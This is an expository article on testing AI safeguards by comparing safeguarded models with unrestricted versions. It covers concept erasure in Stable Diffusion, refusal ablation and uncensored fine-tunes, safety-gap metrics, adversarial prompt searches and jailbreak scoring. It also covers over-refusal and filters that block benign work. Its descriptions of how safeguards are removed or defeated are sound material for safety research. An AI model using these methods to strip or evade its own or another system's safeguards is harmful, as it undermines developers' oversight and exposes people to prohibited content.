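# Comparing safeguarded and unrestricted versions of AI models to find safety failures

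## Safeguarded and unrestricted versions, and why testers compare them

Developers of generative AI models, which produce text or images, usually try to keep some content out of the outputs, such as sexual images or instructions for weapons. They train the model further, edit its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour), or filter its inputs and outputs. The result is a *safeguarded version* of the model. Often there is also an *unrestricted version*, a closely related model without those safeguards. A tester who has both can run them on the same inputs and compare the results to find inputs on which the safeguards fail.

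One simple pair comes from Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models that draw a picture from a written description (a prompt). In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) trained version 1.4 further to stop it from drawing nudity. They ran the original and altered models on the 4,703 prompts in the Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark and counted the images in which an automatic detector, NudeNet, found exposed body parts. The original model produced 796 such images and the altered one 134.

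The detector flagged 796 of the original model's images for nudity and 134 of the altered model's, about one sixth as many. A tester with only the altered model would see 134 failures in 4,703 prompts, or 2.8%, and might conclude that the erasure had nearly succeeded. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) later measured a similar rate for the same erasure method, 2.36% of images. But on 3,907 of the prompts, 83% of the benchmark, the original model produced nothing that the detector flagged, so a safeguard that did nothing would also have passed on those prompts. Testing the original model also gives the tester a list of the prompts that lead to nudity without the safeguard, which is where a closer search should start.

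### How the models produce images and text

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, the developer adds random noise to a picture and has the network predict that noise from the noisy picture, its caption and a number $t$ that represents how far the noising has gone. Training reduces the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, and repeats this over many steps until a picture is left. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed representation of the image, the latent $z$, and a separate decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

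The prompt comes in through the prediction. At each step the program asks for the noise twice, once with the text $c$ and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The term in brackets is the text's contribution. This technique is called classifier-free guidance, and several safeguards for image models work by reversing the sign of that term.

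A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $s_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If two models share a vocabulary, a tester can compare them one token at a time, before either has finished an answer.

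### What the safeguards do

Refusal training is the usual safeguard inside a language model. Developers continue training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which raises the scores of tokens that begin a refusal after such a request. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model, with RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained relative with the same 28-layer architecture. The safety training used only about 15,000 examples, including roughly 10,000 plain harmful queries and 5,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing.

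Concept erasure is the method behind the nudity example. Gandikota and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy against it. Write $\epsilon^*_c$ for the noise that the frozen copy predicts when the prompt names the unwanted concept $c$, and $\epsilon^*_0$ for its prediction on the same partly denoised image without a prompt. Training moves the second copy's prediction for a prompt that names $c$ towards this target:

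$$\text{target} = \epsilon^*_0 - \eta\,[\epsilon^*_c - \epsilon^*_0]$$

The bracket is the same as in guidance, but with a minus sign in front, so the new model is trained to steer away from what the text would have added. The unrestricted version supplies the training targets for the safeguarded one, so no new pictures are needed. Raising the strength $\eta$ removes more nudity but also makes ordinary objects in the model's images harder for a classifier to recognise. At $\eta = 1$, the method removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 7%. At $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

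Erasure can also be shallow. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes in turn, the share of images that a classifier recognised as the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average. For churches it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model left out the crosses but still generated the buildings. The team also argued that users could not easily get round erasure even if they had the weights, but later work gives reason to doubt this for erasure in general. In *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), the more recent Co-Erasing method suppressed its target concepts well at first but lost much of that effect after ordinary fine-tuning, the further training by which users adapt a model to their own pictures.

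Guidance-based safeguards apply the subtraction while the model generates an image and leave its weights unchanged. Examples include Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts, in which the user or operator lists what the picture should not contain. These safeguards are easy to add, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch them off. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) presents a newer variant for Stable Diffusion 1.4, XL and 3. In its comparisons, the older methods often failed to suppress nudity when given adversarial prompts, which are written to defeat the safeguard.

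An output filter is a separate classifier that inspects the finished image or text. The first Stable Diffusion release came with one, and users soon published ways to disable it. Users can't do this when the company keeps the model on its own servers, and filters of this kind now distinguish the two versions in some of the strongest commercial pairs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. At the line's launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that a different and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics, and that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1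 release says the classifiers still block some benign uses. Mythos has looser safeguards in cybersecurity and biology but keeps others, so a model is "unrestricted" only relative to the content being tested.

Developers can also filter the training data to remove the kinds of images the model should not produce. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, this meant training again from scratch, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. The retrained model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on the 4,703 prompts. Version 2.1, also trained on filtered data, still produced nudity in the tests reported in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025).

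### Differential testing and the oracle problem

The practice of running two systems side by side comes from ordinary software testing. A test is useful only if testers have some way to tell whether the result is right, which they call an oracle. They do not need one to recognize a crash as a failure, since a crash is never the right result. Compilers, which translate a programmer's source code into machine instructions, are much harder to test. If a tester gives a compiler a randomly generated 500-line C program, nobody knows beforehand what the translated program should print. To work it out by hand, the tester would have to follow the computer's steps one by one.

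McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described a method that he and his colleagues had used at the computer makers DIGITAL and Compaq to test software without knowing the right answer. They gave the same program to several C compilers and treated any result that differed from the rest as a possible bug. Using computer time instead of human judgement made it practical to run millions of tests. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), about a later generator of random C programs named Csmith, explains that if the outputs of two compilers differ, one of the compilers is wrong. *Oracles for Random Testing* lists the method among several substitutes for a known answer. Another is to rewrite the input in a way that should leave the output unchanged and check that it does.

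The rule must be applied with care because the C standard leaves some constructs open, so two compilers can treat them differently and both be correct. McKeeman's team therefore rebuilt every program that had produced a difference with a check around each arithmetic operation, and discarded the case if the program broke the standard. They also compared old compilers with their replacements, where every difference is worth examining, although many are improvements.

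Testers still compare two versions of one system, which is closer to comparing safeguarded and unrestricted models than comparing rival systems is. In *DiffTestGen*, Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026) use a language model to write tests that compare a program before and after a code change. They count a behavioural difference if only one version raises an error, if both raise errors of different types, or if neither raises an error and the outputs differ. Their tool exposed differences in 78.2% of 463 code changes. Programmers change code in order to change behaviour, so most of these differences need not be bugs. The comparison alone can't show which ones are, so Hu and colleagues pass the differences to another tool, Testora, which checks them against the developer's description of the change.

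Machine learning made the shortage of oracles worse. Training infers a neural network's rules from data, so nobody writes them down. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) points out that there is no oracle for checking the values that training produces. Testers usually have people label test data instead, which is slow and tends to miss rare cases.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, carried McKeeman's idea over to neural networks. They took several networks trained for the same task, such as steering a car from camera images, and started from an input that all of them classified alike, as class $c$. Then they changed the input step by step to increase this quantity:

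$$\Big(\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\Big) + \lambda_2\, f_n(x)$$

$F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. The large bracket grows when one randomly chosen network, $j$, gives the class a lower probability while the others still give it a high one, so maximizing it favors inputs on which the networks disagree. The last term is the output of a neuron $n$ that no earlier test had activated, and including it directs the search toward unused parts of the networks. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. Unlike a compiler, a neural network is differentiable, so the program can compute how each small change to the input would affect the total and then move in the best direction.

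The neuron term replaces a common measure of how thoroughly ordinary software has been tested, the share of program lines that the tests execute. That measure is useless for a neural network because almost any input runs all the code. In every network that Pei and colleagues tried, ten random inputs executed 100% of the lines but activated no more than 34% of the neurons. They defined *neuron coverage* as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. DeepXplore's inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of randomly picked inputs. Later research has disputed how well neuron coverage measures the quality of a test.

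The method found thousands of errors across fifteen networks and five datasets. In one, a driving network correctly steered left, but when the same scene was slightly darker, it turned right, into the guardrail. Pei and colleagues acknowledged that the method cannot find a mistake that all the networks make, because it needs a disagreement between them to produce a test case. They considered this a small problem in practice, because different teams build and train their networks independently, so the networks would rarely all make the same mistake.

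### When agreement is the failure

A safeguarded model and its unrestricted counterpart are far from independent. One is usually derived from the other, and it has been deliberately altered so that the two disagree on certain inputs. Each input has four possible outcomes.

| | Safeguarded version produces prohibited content | Safeguarded version does not |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted version produces prohibited content | Shared failure | Disagreement, usually because the safeguard worked |
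| Unrestricted version does not | Target-only failure | No prohibited content from either; says little about the safeguard |

Testers who compare compilers look for disagreement, which signals a possible bug. When they compare a safeguarded model with an unrestricted one, disagreement is mostly good news, so they look for agreement on prohibited content, which DeepXplore cannot detect. Zhao and Dong (2025) state this rule for text in *Jinx*, a set of openly released language models that don't refuse requests. They write that a safety-trained model's alignment has failed when it gives harmful output similar to an unrestricted model's.

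The old rule of searching for disagreement would work badly for nudity, because it would mostly find cases where the safeguard worked. The original model produced nudity on 796 prompts, and the altered model produced 134 flagged images in all, so on at least 662 of those prompts the two models disagreed because the erasure had worked. The only kind of disagreement that matters is the *target-only failure*, in which the safeguarded version produces something prohibited and the unrestricted version does not. Some of these failures happen by chance, since both kinds of model use random numbers and the same prompt can give different results. Others may come from a weakness that the safeguard introduced.

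The table includes the word "usually" because a safeguarded model may fail to produce the content as a result of more general damage from the alteration. When Gandikota and colleagues erased the French horn, recognition of the other nine objects fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. Some disagreements between that model and its original come from this wider damage, and a tester who attributes them all to a well-targeted safeguard will overrate the safeguard.

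Because of this reversal, a safety tester needs an oracle, which McKeeman avoided by comparing one compiler's output with another's. When two versions of a model agree, the agreement alone doesn't show whether both drew a nude or both drew a teapot. A *judge* has to label the outputs as prohibited or acceptable. The judge can be a classifier such as NudeNet, a language model, or a person.

With a judge in place, the basic quantity of the comparison is a conditional probability, the chance that the safeguarded version fails on an input given that the unrestricted version produces the content:

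$$P(\text{safeguarded fails} \mid \text{unrestricted produces}) = \frac{\text{shared failures}}{\text{shared failures} + \text{inputs on which only the unrestricted version produces it}}$$

To compute the conditional rate, a tester needs the results for each input, not just the totals. If all 134 flagged images came from prompts on which the original also drew nudity, the rate would be 134 in 796, or 16.8%. If some came from prompts on which only the altered model drew nudity, the rate would be lower, and it could be as low as zero given the published counts. A rate near the upper end seems more likely because the altered model is a copy of the original trained to avoid nudity, but this is a guess that the counts can't confirm.

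This problem does not always arise. The language model Qwen3-32B refused 89% of the requests in a set of 100 harmful ones, and Zhao and Dong's unrestricted variant of it refused none. If every answer short of a refusal counts as prohibited content, the condition excludes no requests, and the conditional rate is the 11% that Qwen3-32B did not refuse. Counting this way can overstate the attacker's success, because a model can answer without saying anything harmful. Qwen3-32B also judged which answers were refusals.

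The rate also depends on the inputs as well as the model. It is generally higher for prompts that an attacker has tuned against the safeguard than for ordinary prompts. Papers on attacks report the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the attack obtains the prohibited output. Readers need to know whether those test cases include inputs for which even the unrestricted version would not have produced that output.

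### What the second model is used for

If the judge finds prohibited content in the safeguarded version's output, that is a failure whatever another model would have done, so testers do not need a second model to identify it. The unrestricted version has other uses, and studies that include one do not always specify which use is intended.

Testers can also use the unrestricted version to select test inputs. They first run a large pool of prompts through it and keep those that yield the prohibited content. In the nudity example, this would have reduced 4,703 prompts to 796. The drawback is that this also discards any input on which only the safeguarded version fails.

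More ambitiously, testers can use the comparison to guide a search. DeepXplore changed inputs to make networks disagree, whereas a safety tester can change a prompt to bring the safeguarded version's behaviour closer to the unrestricted version's. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) do this for image models in *Prompting4Debugging* by matching noise predictions. A search that follows gradients needs access to the model's weights (white-box access). A tester who sees only inputs and outputs (black-box access) has to search by trial and error.

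Calibration requires no search. A safeguarded model's raw score reflects both the safeguard and everything else that influences the model, so testers subtract the unrestricted version's score on the same inputs to estimate the safeguard's effect. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) does this for refusals in several languages on XSTest, a benchmark for catching models that refuse too readily. In Arabic, the safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B refused 17% and 15% of the prompts, respectively. The versions without safety training refused 11% and 1%. Safety training therefore increased refusals more in Gemma (14 percentage points) than in Qwen (6 points), although the safety-trained Qwen refused more prompts overall.

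## Where the unrestricted version comes from and what else it changes

Subtracting one version's score from the other's isolates the safeguard's effect only if the two versions are otherwise identical. They usually differ in other ways too, and how much depends on where the unrestricted version came from.

### Models that predate the safeguard

For an image model with an erased concept, the obvious reference is the original release. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the version that Gandikota and colleagues trained to avoid nudity is an altered copy of it. The two share an architecture and most of what the model learned from its training pictures. Erasure also causes collateral damage, such as the poorer drawing of other objects after the French horn was erased. Stable Diffusion 2.0 has no matching unrestricted version because its developers trained it from scratch on filtered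 pictures. Comparing it with 1.4 would mix the effect of the filtering with the effects of every other change between the two training runs.

A language model starts as a *base model*, trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and they often teach refusal in the same stage. Many developers of open models also publish the base weights. The base model has the same architecture as the finished one and most of the same knowledge, but it lacks both the refusals and the conversational training. Given a harmful question, it may continue with more questions of the same kind, so the tester can't tell whether it knows the answer. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that software for testing chat models may also need changes before it works on base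 models. Some attacks on language models also use saved copies from the middle of training (checkpoints), or blends of two versions' weights.

A developer can instead train a model to be helpful in conversation but leave out the training that teaches it to refuse. This *helpful-only* model answers in the same format as the finished product and should have much the same skills, so it is a better reference than a base model. Its training still differs from the product's, so their abilities can differ slightly.

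Outsiders rarely get to use an unrestricted version of a model. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with them, describes a helpful-only version without any safeguards. Anthropic lets external evaluators test the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. It also ran the helpful-only version through a test of automated influence campaigns, because a model that refused would have scored low regardless of its skill. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being influenced were simulated.

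### Models with the safeguard taken out

Most testers outside the large companies use a model whose refusals somebody removed after its release. One method is to fine-tune the model on examples of compliance. Some researchers use public "uncensored" fine-tunes, such as the Dolphin series, as a reference for scoring outputs. Another method is refusal ablation, or *abliteration*. In many open chat models, refusal depends heavily on one direction in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Suppressing that direction makes the model refuse less without further training. Both methods require the weights, so they work only on open models, but testers can download models already modified this way from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

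Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, applied both methods to two families of open models and measured what changed. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (weights) in the Qwen-2.5 family and from 1 billion to 405 billion in the Llama-3 family. The team took three measurements before and after removing the safeguards:

- *Knowledge*, as accuracy on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions related to biology, chemistry and cyber attacks. The questions themselves are harmless. The program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D, so it gets an answer even from a model that was about to refuse.
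- *Compliance*, as the share of open-ended dangerous requests that the model answers. The team wrote 1,111 of these with the help of another language model, and an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, decided whether each response complied.
- *Quality*, as another model's ratings of the answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

The third measurement is the most direct evidence of what else the removal changes. The judge typically rated answers from fine-tuned Llama models 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original's, with smaller losses in larger models. Ablation left answer quality about the same. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also lowered quality, so at least some of the loss probably comes from the fine-tuning itself. A tester who compares an original model with an uncensored fine-tune may therefore be using a reference that is worse at answering questions in general.

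The label "uncensored" doesn't guarantee that a model has stopped refusing. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) downloaded ablated versions of four small open models and compared their refusal rates with those of the originals. On one set of harmful requests, ablation cut refusals by Qwen2.5-3B from 96% to 6%, but refusals fell only from 98% to 79% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 98% to 75% for Gemma 3 4B, and from 95% to 47% for Mistral 7B. If the ablated Llama model were used as the unrestricted version, it would refuse about four fifths of the requests. The conditional failure rate would then exclude those requests, even though a better reference model might have answered them.

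A model that stops refusing can still be bad at the task. In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) weakened refusal in three small Qwen2.5 models in several ways and tested the results on legitimate security tasks, general tasks and harmful requests. The simplest form of ablation raised the average security score only from 0.46 to 0.50, while compliance with harmful requests rose from 10% to 47%. Fine-tuning on other legitimate security tasks raised the score to 0.87, with 13% compliance. The compliance rates are rough because there were only ten harmful requests, but the difference in security scores is large and came mostly from training on security tasks. A tester who used the fine-tuned model as the reference and attributed its whole advantage to missing safeguards would greatly overestimate how much the safeguards had limited the original model's performance.

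### The gap between the versions, and why it grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to know how much danger a safeguard hides. The direct way would be to ask for real weapons instructions and have experts check them, but they knew of no such benchmark and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. They multiplied two of their measurements instead:

$$E = \text{accuracy on the knowledge questions} \times \text{compliance with dangerous requests}$$

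$$\text{safety gap} = E_{\text{safeguards removed}} - E_{\text{original}}$$

In the biology tests on Llama-3, the original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95%. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, with or without safeguards. $E$ therefore stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models but increased with size in the altered ones. The gap in $E$ between original and altered models also widened with size in the Qwen family.

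The gap in $E$ between the original and altered models widens with size mainly because larger models have more knowledge. The originals refuse nearly everything at every size, which keeps their $E$ close to zero, while the altered models answer most requests, so their $E$ rises with their knowledge. A developer who tested only the safeguarded versions would see almost no difference in $E$ between a small model and a very large one.

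The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Random guessing gets 25% on four-choice questions, so a model that complied with every request but answered at random would still have an $E$ of 0.25. The formula also assumes that a model that can pick the right letter on a harmless question can write a useful answer to a dangerous one. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may overestimate the danger if this assumption is wrong. The Llama models come from three releases, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, so they differ in more than size. The 70-billion-parameter model, the only one from release 3.3, complied with dangerous requests much more often than the others even with its safeguards in place. The team could not run ablation on the 405-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it in a compressed form.

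### Hidden abilities and missing ones

Removing the safeguards had little effect on accuracy, which suggests that the safety training had left the dangerous knowledge in place and taught the models not to use it. Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish these safeguards from those that limit what a model can do, such as leaving documents about biological weapons out of the training data. A model trained without those documents may lack the dangerous ability altogether, instead of having it and not using it.

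An ablated copy of a model trained on filtered data is a poor reference for testing the filtering. The copy no longer refuses, but it has the same gaps in its knowledge as the safeguarded version, so neither produces the prohibited content. The input then lands in the cell of the four-way table that is little help in judging the safeguard, even if the filtering worked perfectly. Measuring the effect of the filtering would require a second model trained in the same way on the unfiltered data, and few people outside the developer could afford the computing time to make one. The closest public substitute is the earlier release. Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced about half as many flagged images as version 1.4 on the nudity benchmark, but those totals don't show how much of the reduction the filtering caused.

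*Unlearning* falls somewhere in between. Developers train a finished model to lose a particular ability, but Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning brought such abilities back. So if an ablated model can't answer a dangerous question, the ability may be missing or only suppressed in some other way. Fine-tuning might reveal which, but fine-tuning on detailed harmful answers could also teach the model something it didn't know.

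### Why a pair needs control tasks

The best evidence on how misleading a pair can be comes from *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, by the same two researchers, David and Gervais (2026). They tested language models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps. The agents had 30 small tasks on deliberately flawed code in an isolated test environment. In some tasks, the agent had to locate a flaw or report on it. In others, it had to check whether an attacker could reach the flaw, show that it could be triggered, or confirm that a repair worked. An automatic check determined whether each attempt succeeded.

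David and Gervais compared four official models with less restricted derivatives that other people had published. Each version attempted every security task five times, for 150 runs per version. One official model also repeated the tasks under two further prompts, for a total of 1,500 security runs. Another 800 runs used control tasks with nothing to refuse: 12 ordinary coding tasks and 8 short programming repairs in the style of standard benchmarks. The table gives the success rates, with the official model first and the less restricted one second.

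| Pair | Security tasks | Ordinary coding | Standard repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% / 14.0% | 0.0% / 40.0% | 0.0% / 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% / 10.7% | 0.0% / 51.7% | 0.0% / 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% / 2.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.5% / 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% / 0.0% | 1.7% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Safety training probably didn't stop the official Gemma models from doing legitimate security work, although the security results alone suggest that it did. In the control tasks, the less restricted models had an even bigger advantage on ordinary coding, and the records of the 31B pair's security runs show no refusals by either version. Telling the official 31B model that the work was authorised didn't help. In one run it opened the right file but wrote a plausible report about the wrong function. Overall, its reports named the expected part of the code about half as often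 as the less restricted version's did.

The official Gemma models solved none of the 200 control runs, which is strange for models of their size and suggests that something about the test setup suited them badly. Part of the problem was the required format for tool calls. On a subset of ten tasks with a strict version of the controlling software, the official 31B model failed on the format in all 50 runs, while the derivative did so in one. When David and Gervais made the software less strict, the official model's format failures disappeared but it still solved nothing, while the derivative's successes rose from 5 to 10, so the format can't be the whole explanation. Different people had also prepared the compressed copies of the two 26B models. A fault in one copy, or in the template that wraps each message, could lower its score for reasons unrelated to safety.

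In the other two pairs, the official model succeeded more often. The Qwen derivative succeeded in 3 of 150 runs and the official model in 8, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.18$). Ablation clearly damaged the Llama model, at least for this kind of work. The ablated model failed at using the tools in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the official model, and completed no task. So the finding that ablation leaves trivia answers intact doesn't extend to longer work with tools.

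A damaged reference also distorts the search for safety failures. If a policy had prohibited these security tasks, a tester would record five target-only failures, because the official Llama model completed five runs and its derivative completed none. The tester might then look for a weakness that the safety training had introduced, but more likely, the derivative could no longer operate the tools. If the reference is better at the task than the safeguarded version, as with Gemma, the tester would instead credit the safeguard for task failures caused by incompetence.

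David and Gervais set four conditions for blaming a gap on safety training. The less restricted version must do better on matched runs. The official version must refuse more, hold back more or leave out more of the security work. The losses must occur in steps that the security work requires. Finally, the control tasks must not show a similar gap, a condition the Gemma pairs fail.

A rough way to use the controls is to subtract the gap on benign tasks from the gap on restricted ones. For Gemma 4 31B, that gives 13.3 − 40.0 = −26.7 points. The negative number shouldn't be taken literally, because the coding tasks may have been easier, and a model that already scores zero can't do any worse. But the result shows no sign of a loss specific to security. Controls are most informative when they match the restricted tasks in difficulty, length and tools, and when the safeguarded version can solve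 at least some of them.

Repeated attempts can also make a gap look more certain than it is, since five attempts at one task are not five independent tests. When David and Gervais counted each run separately, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 31B pair's was about 1 in 90,000. When they counted each task as one unit, it was about 1 in 42. In their tests, no version of Gemma completed any of the 12 tasks that involved triggering a flaw or confirming a repair, so those tasks were too hard to show whether the safeguards had any effect.

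### When the versions also have different tools

Yu and colleagues used their four pairs of small models to study search agents. They tested the safeguarded models with and without Wikipedia or web search, and the ablated models without it. The safeguarded models refused less often when they could search. On one social bias benchmark, Llama 3.2 3B refused 80% of requests on its own and 45% to 50% as an agent. The ablated version refused 74%, so search weakened refusal more than ablation did in this test.

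Yu and colleagues conclude from results like this that such agents often behave less safely than uncensored models without search. Their scores support this much better for bias than for harmful content. Leaving out the agents with extra safety instructions, there are 24 comparisons between a safeguarded agent and its ablated counterpart on bias and 24 on harmfulness. The agent scored worse in 15 of the bias comparisons but in only 2 of the harmfulness ones, both for Mistral and by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

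The study also has no ablated models with access to search. An agent built on a safeguarded model differs from the ablated model in both its safeguards and its tools, so the results can't show how much protection the safeguards still gave once the agent could search. A fourth group of ablated agents would have shown this. Yu and colleagues did control for the effect of search with 250 harmless prompts. Llama scored 4.39 without search and 4.45 with it, a difference well within chance, so search had not made its answers worse in general.

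### One set of weights with different filters

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos avoid most of these problems because they share the same weights. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the safeguards are the only difference between the 5.2 versions. Nobody has separately fine-tuned, ablated or compressed either one, so any difference in knowledge or skill must come from the safeguards.

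Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, so they also have the same refusal training. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests to its coding and computer-use agents about as often as other recent Claude models did. Comparing the two can therefore show what Fable's additional filters do, but testing what the refusal training does requires the helpful-only version. Whether it counts as a failure when both versions do the same thing also depends on the policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, so if both versions find one, neither has broken a rule.

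The filters also complicate the comparison, because requests they flagged in Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8, a different model. According to Anthropic's system card for that release, Fable 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5 where the filters did not trigger and about the same as Opus 4.8 where they did. On tasks such as writing exploits, where Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8, the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore largely reflects the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts how many users complained in July 2026 that Fable 5 had become less capable, until an outside benchmarking group showed that the weights were unchanged and that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

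Anthropic has published fewer direct comparisons of the two versions than it could have. In the 5 and 5.1 system cards, it used Mythos for evaluations meant to measure underlying ability and Fable for those meant to represent what ordinary users get. The 5.2 card seems to follow the same practice for biology. In one exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. This is evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show how much of the help Fable would have blocked.

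Anthropic did publish one comparison that works as a control task. According to paddo, the 5.1 release was the first to show both versions in the same benchmark table, and Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. A footnote attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had no cybersecurity content. Because both versions have the same weights, the gap is a fairly clean measure of how much the filters reduce performance on harmless work.

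Paddo also reports that in Anthropic's attack tests on the 5.1 release, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. If so, the prohibited output came from a model Mythos users would not have been using, and running the same input on Mythos would do little to explain why the attack worked. For products built this way, testers need to record which model produced each answer before they compare the two versions.

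## Deciding which outputs count as safety failures

A judge has to decide which answers are prohibited, even when the two versions are well matched and the tester knows which model produced each answer. An answer from the unrestricted version shows that the model can answer the request, but not that the answer breaks a rule.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten concerned political activities, and the team judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. If both versions of a model answered all ten, a tester who treated every answer as prohibited would record ten shared failures, even though only one was a clear violation.

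The judge therefore has to label both versions' outputs, and mistakes in either set of labels can distort the conditional failure rate.

### The prompt filter in Prompting4Debugging

Chin and colleagues used both sets of labels to choose prompts for their tests of image models. They generated three images per prompt with each version and called a prompt unsafe for a version if the judge flagged at least one of the three. They kept only prompts that were unsafe for the unrestricted model and safe for the safeguarded one. They reasoned that prompts that already defeat the safeguard are known problems, and that prompts that are harmless without the safeguard can't test it. They then used their search method, P4D, to try to turn the remaining prompts into ones that defeat the safeguard.

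| Content | Safeguard | Prompts before filtering | Prompts kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 854 | 361 | 42% |
| Nudity | SLD-MAX | 854 | 204 | 24% |
| Nudity | SLD-STRONG | 854 | 112 | 13% |
| Nudity | Negative prompt | 854 | 209 | 24% |
| All benchmark categories | SLD-MAX | 4,703 | 1,667 | 35% |
| Cars | ESD | 731 | 91 | 12% |
| French horns | ESD | 305 | 200 | 66% |

ESD is the erasure method of Gandikota and colleagues, and SLD-MAX and SLD-STRONG are two settings of Safe Latent Diffusion. All three work on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was also the unrestricted model. The first three rows should therefore have the same number of nudity prompts that were unsafe without a safeguard, and that number must be at least 361. Only 112 of these prompts remained for SLD-STRONG, so it had failed on at least 249 before any attack.

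An attack success rate calculated on the kept prompts leaves out those earlier failures. Suppose 361 prompts were unsafe without a safeguard, and an attack succeeds on half of each kept set. The reported rate is 50% for both ESD and SLD-STRONG, but with the earlier failures included, ESD has failed on about 180 of the 361 prompts (50%) and SLD-STRONG on about 305 (84%). P4D found failures for a larger share of the kept prompts with ESD than with the other safeguards, although ESD had initially blocked the most nudity prompts. Ranking the safeguards by P4D's success rate alone could therefore reverse their order.

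The other rows are even harder to compare. Chin and colleagues ran the negative prompt on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered its training pictures, so some of the 209 prompts may have passed because of the filtering. The 305 French-horn cases all use the same wording with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise. The success rate on those cases therefore describes results for one prompt across many seeds, whereas the nudity rate covers many prompts.

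Chance also affects which prompts get through the filter. If the safeguarded version produces nudity from a prompt one time in five, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three test images will be clean and the filter will treat the prompt as safe. If a small change to the wording later leads to a "success", that may be due to chance rather than the search. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic classifiers make mistakes, but considered them a low-effort way to treat every method alike. To detect nudity, they used NudeNet with a cutoff of 0.45.

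### Refusals, useless answers and harmful ones

People can usually tell at once whether a picture shows nudity, but text is harder to judge because a response that isn't a refusal can still be useless. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, but the answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

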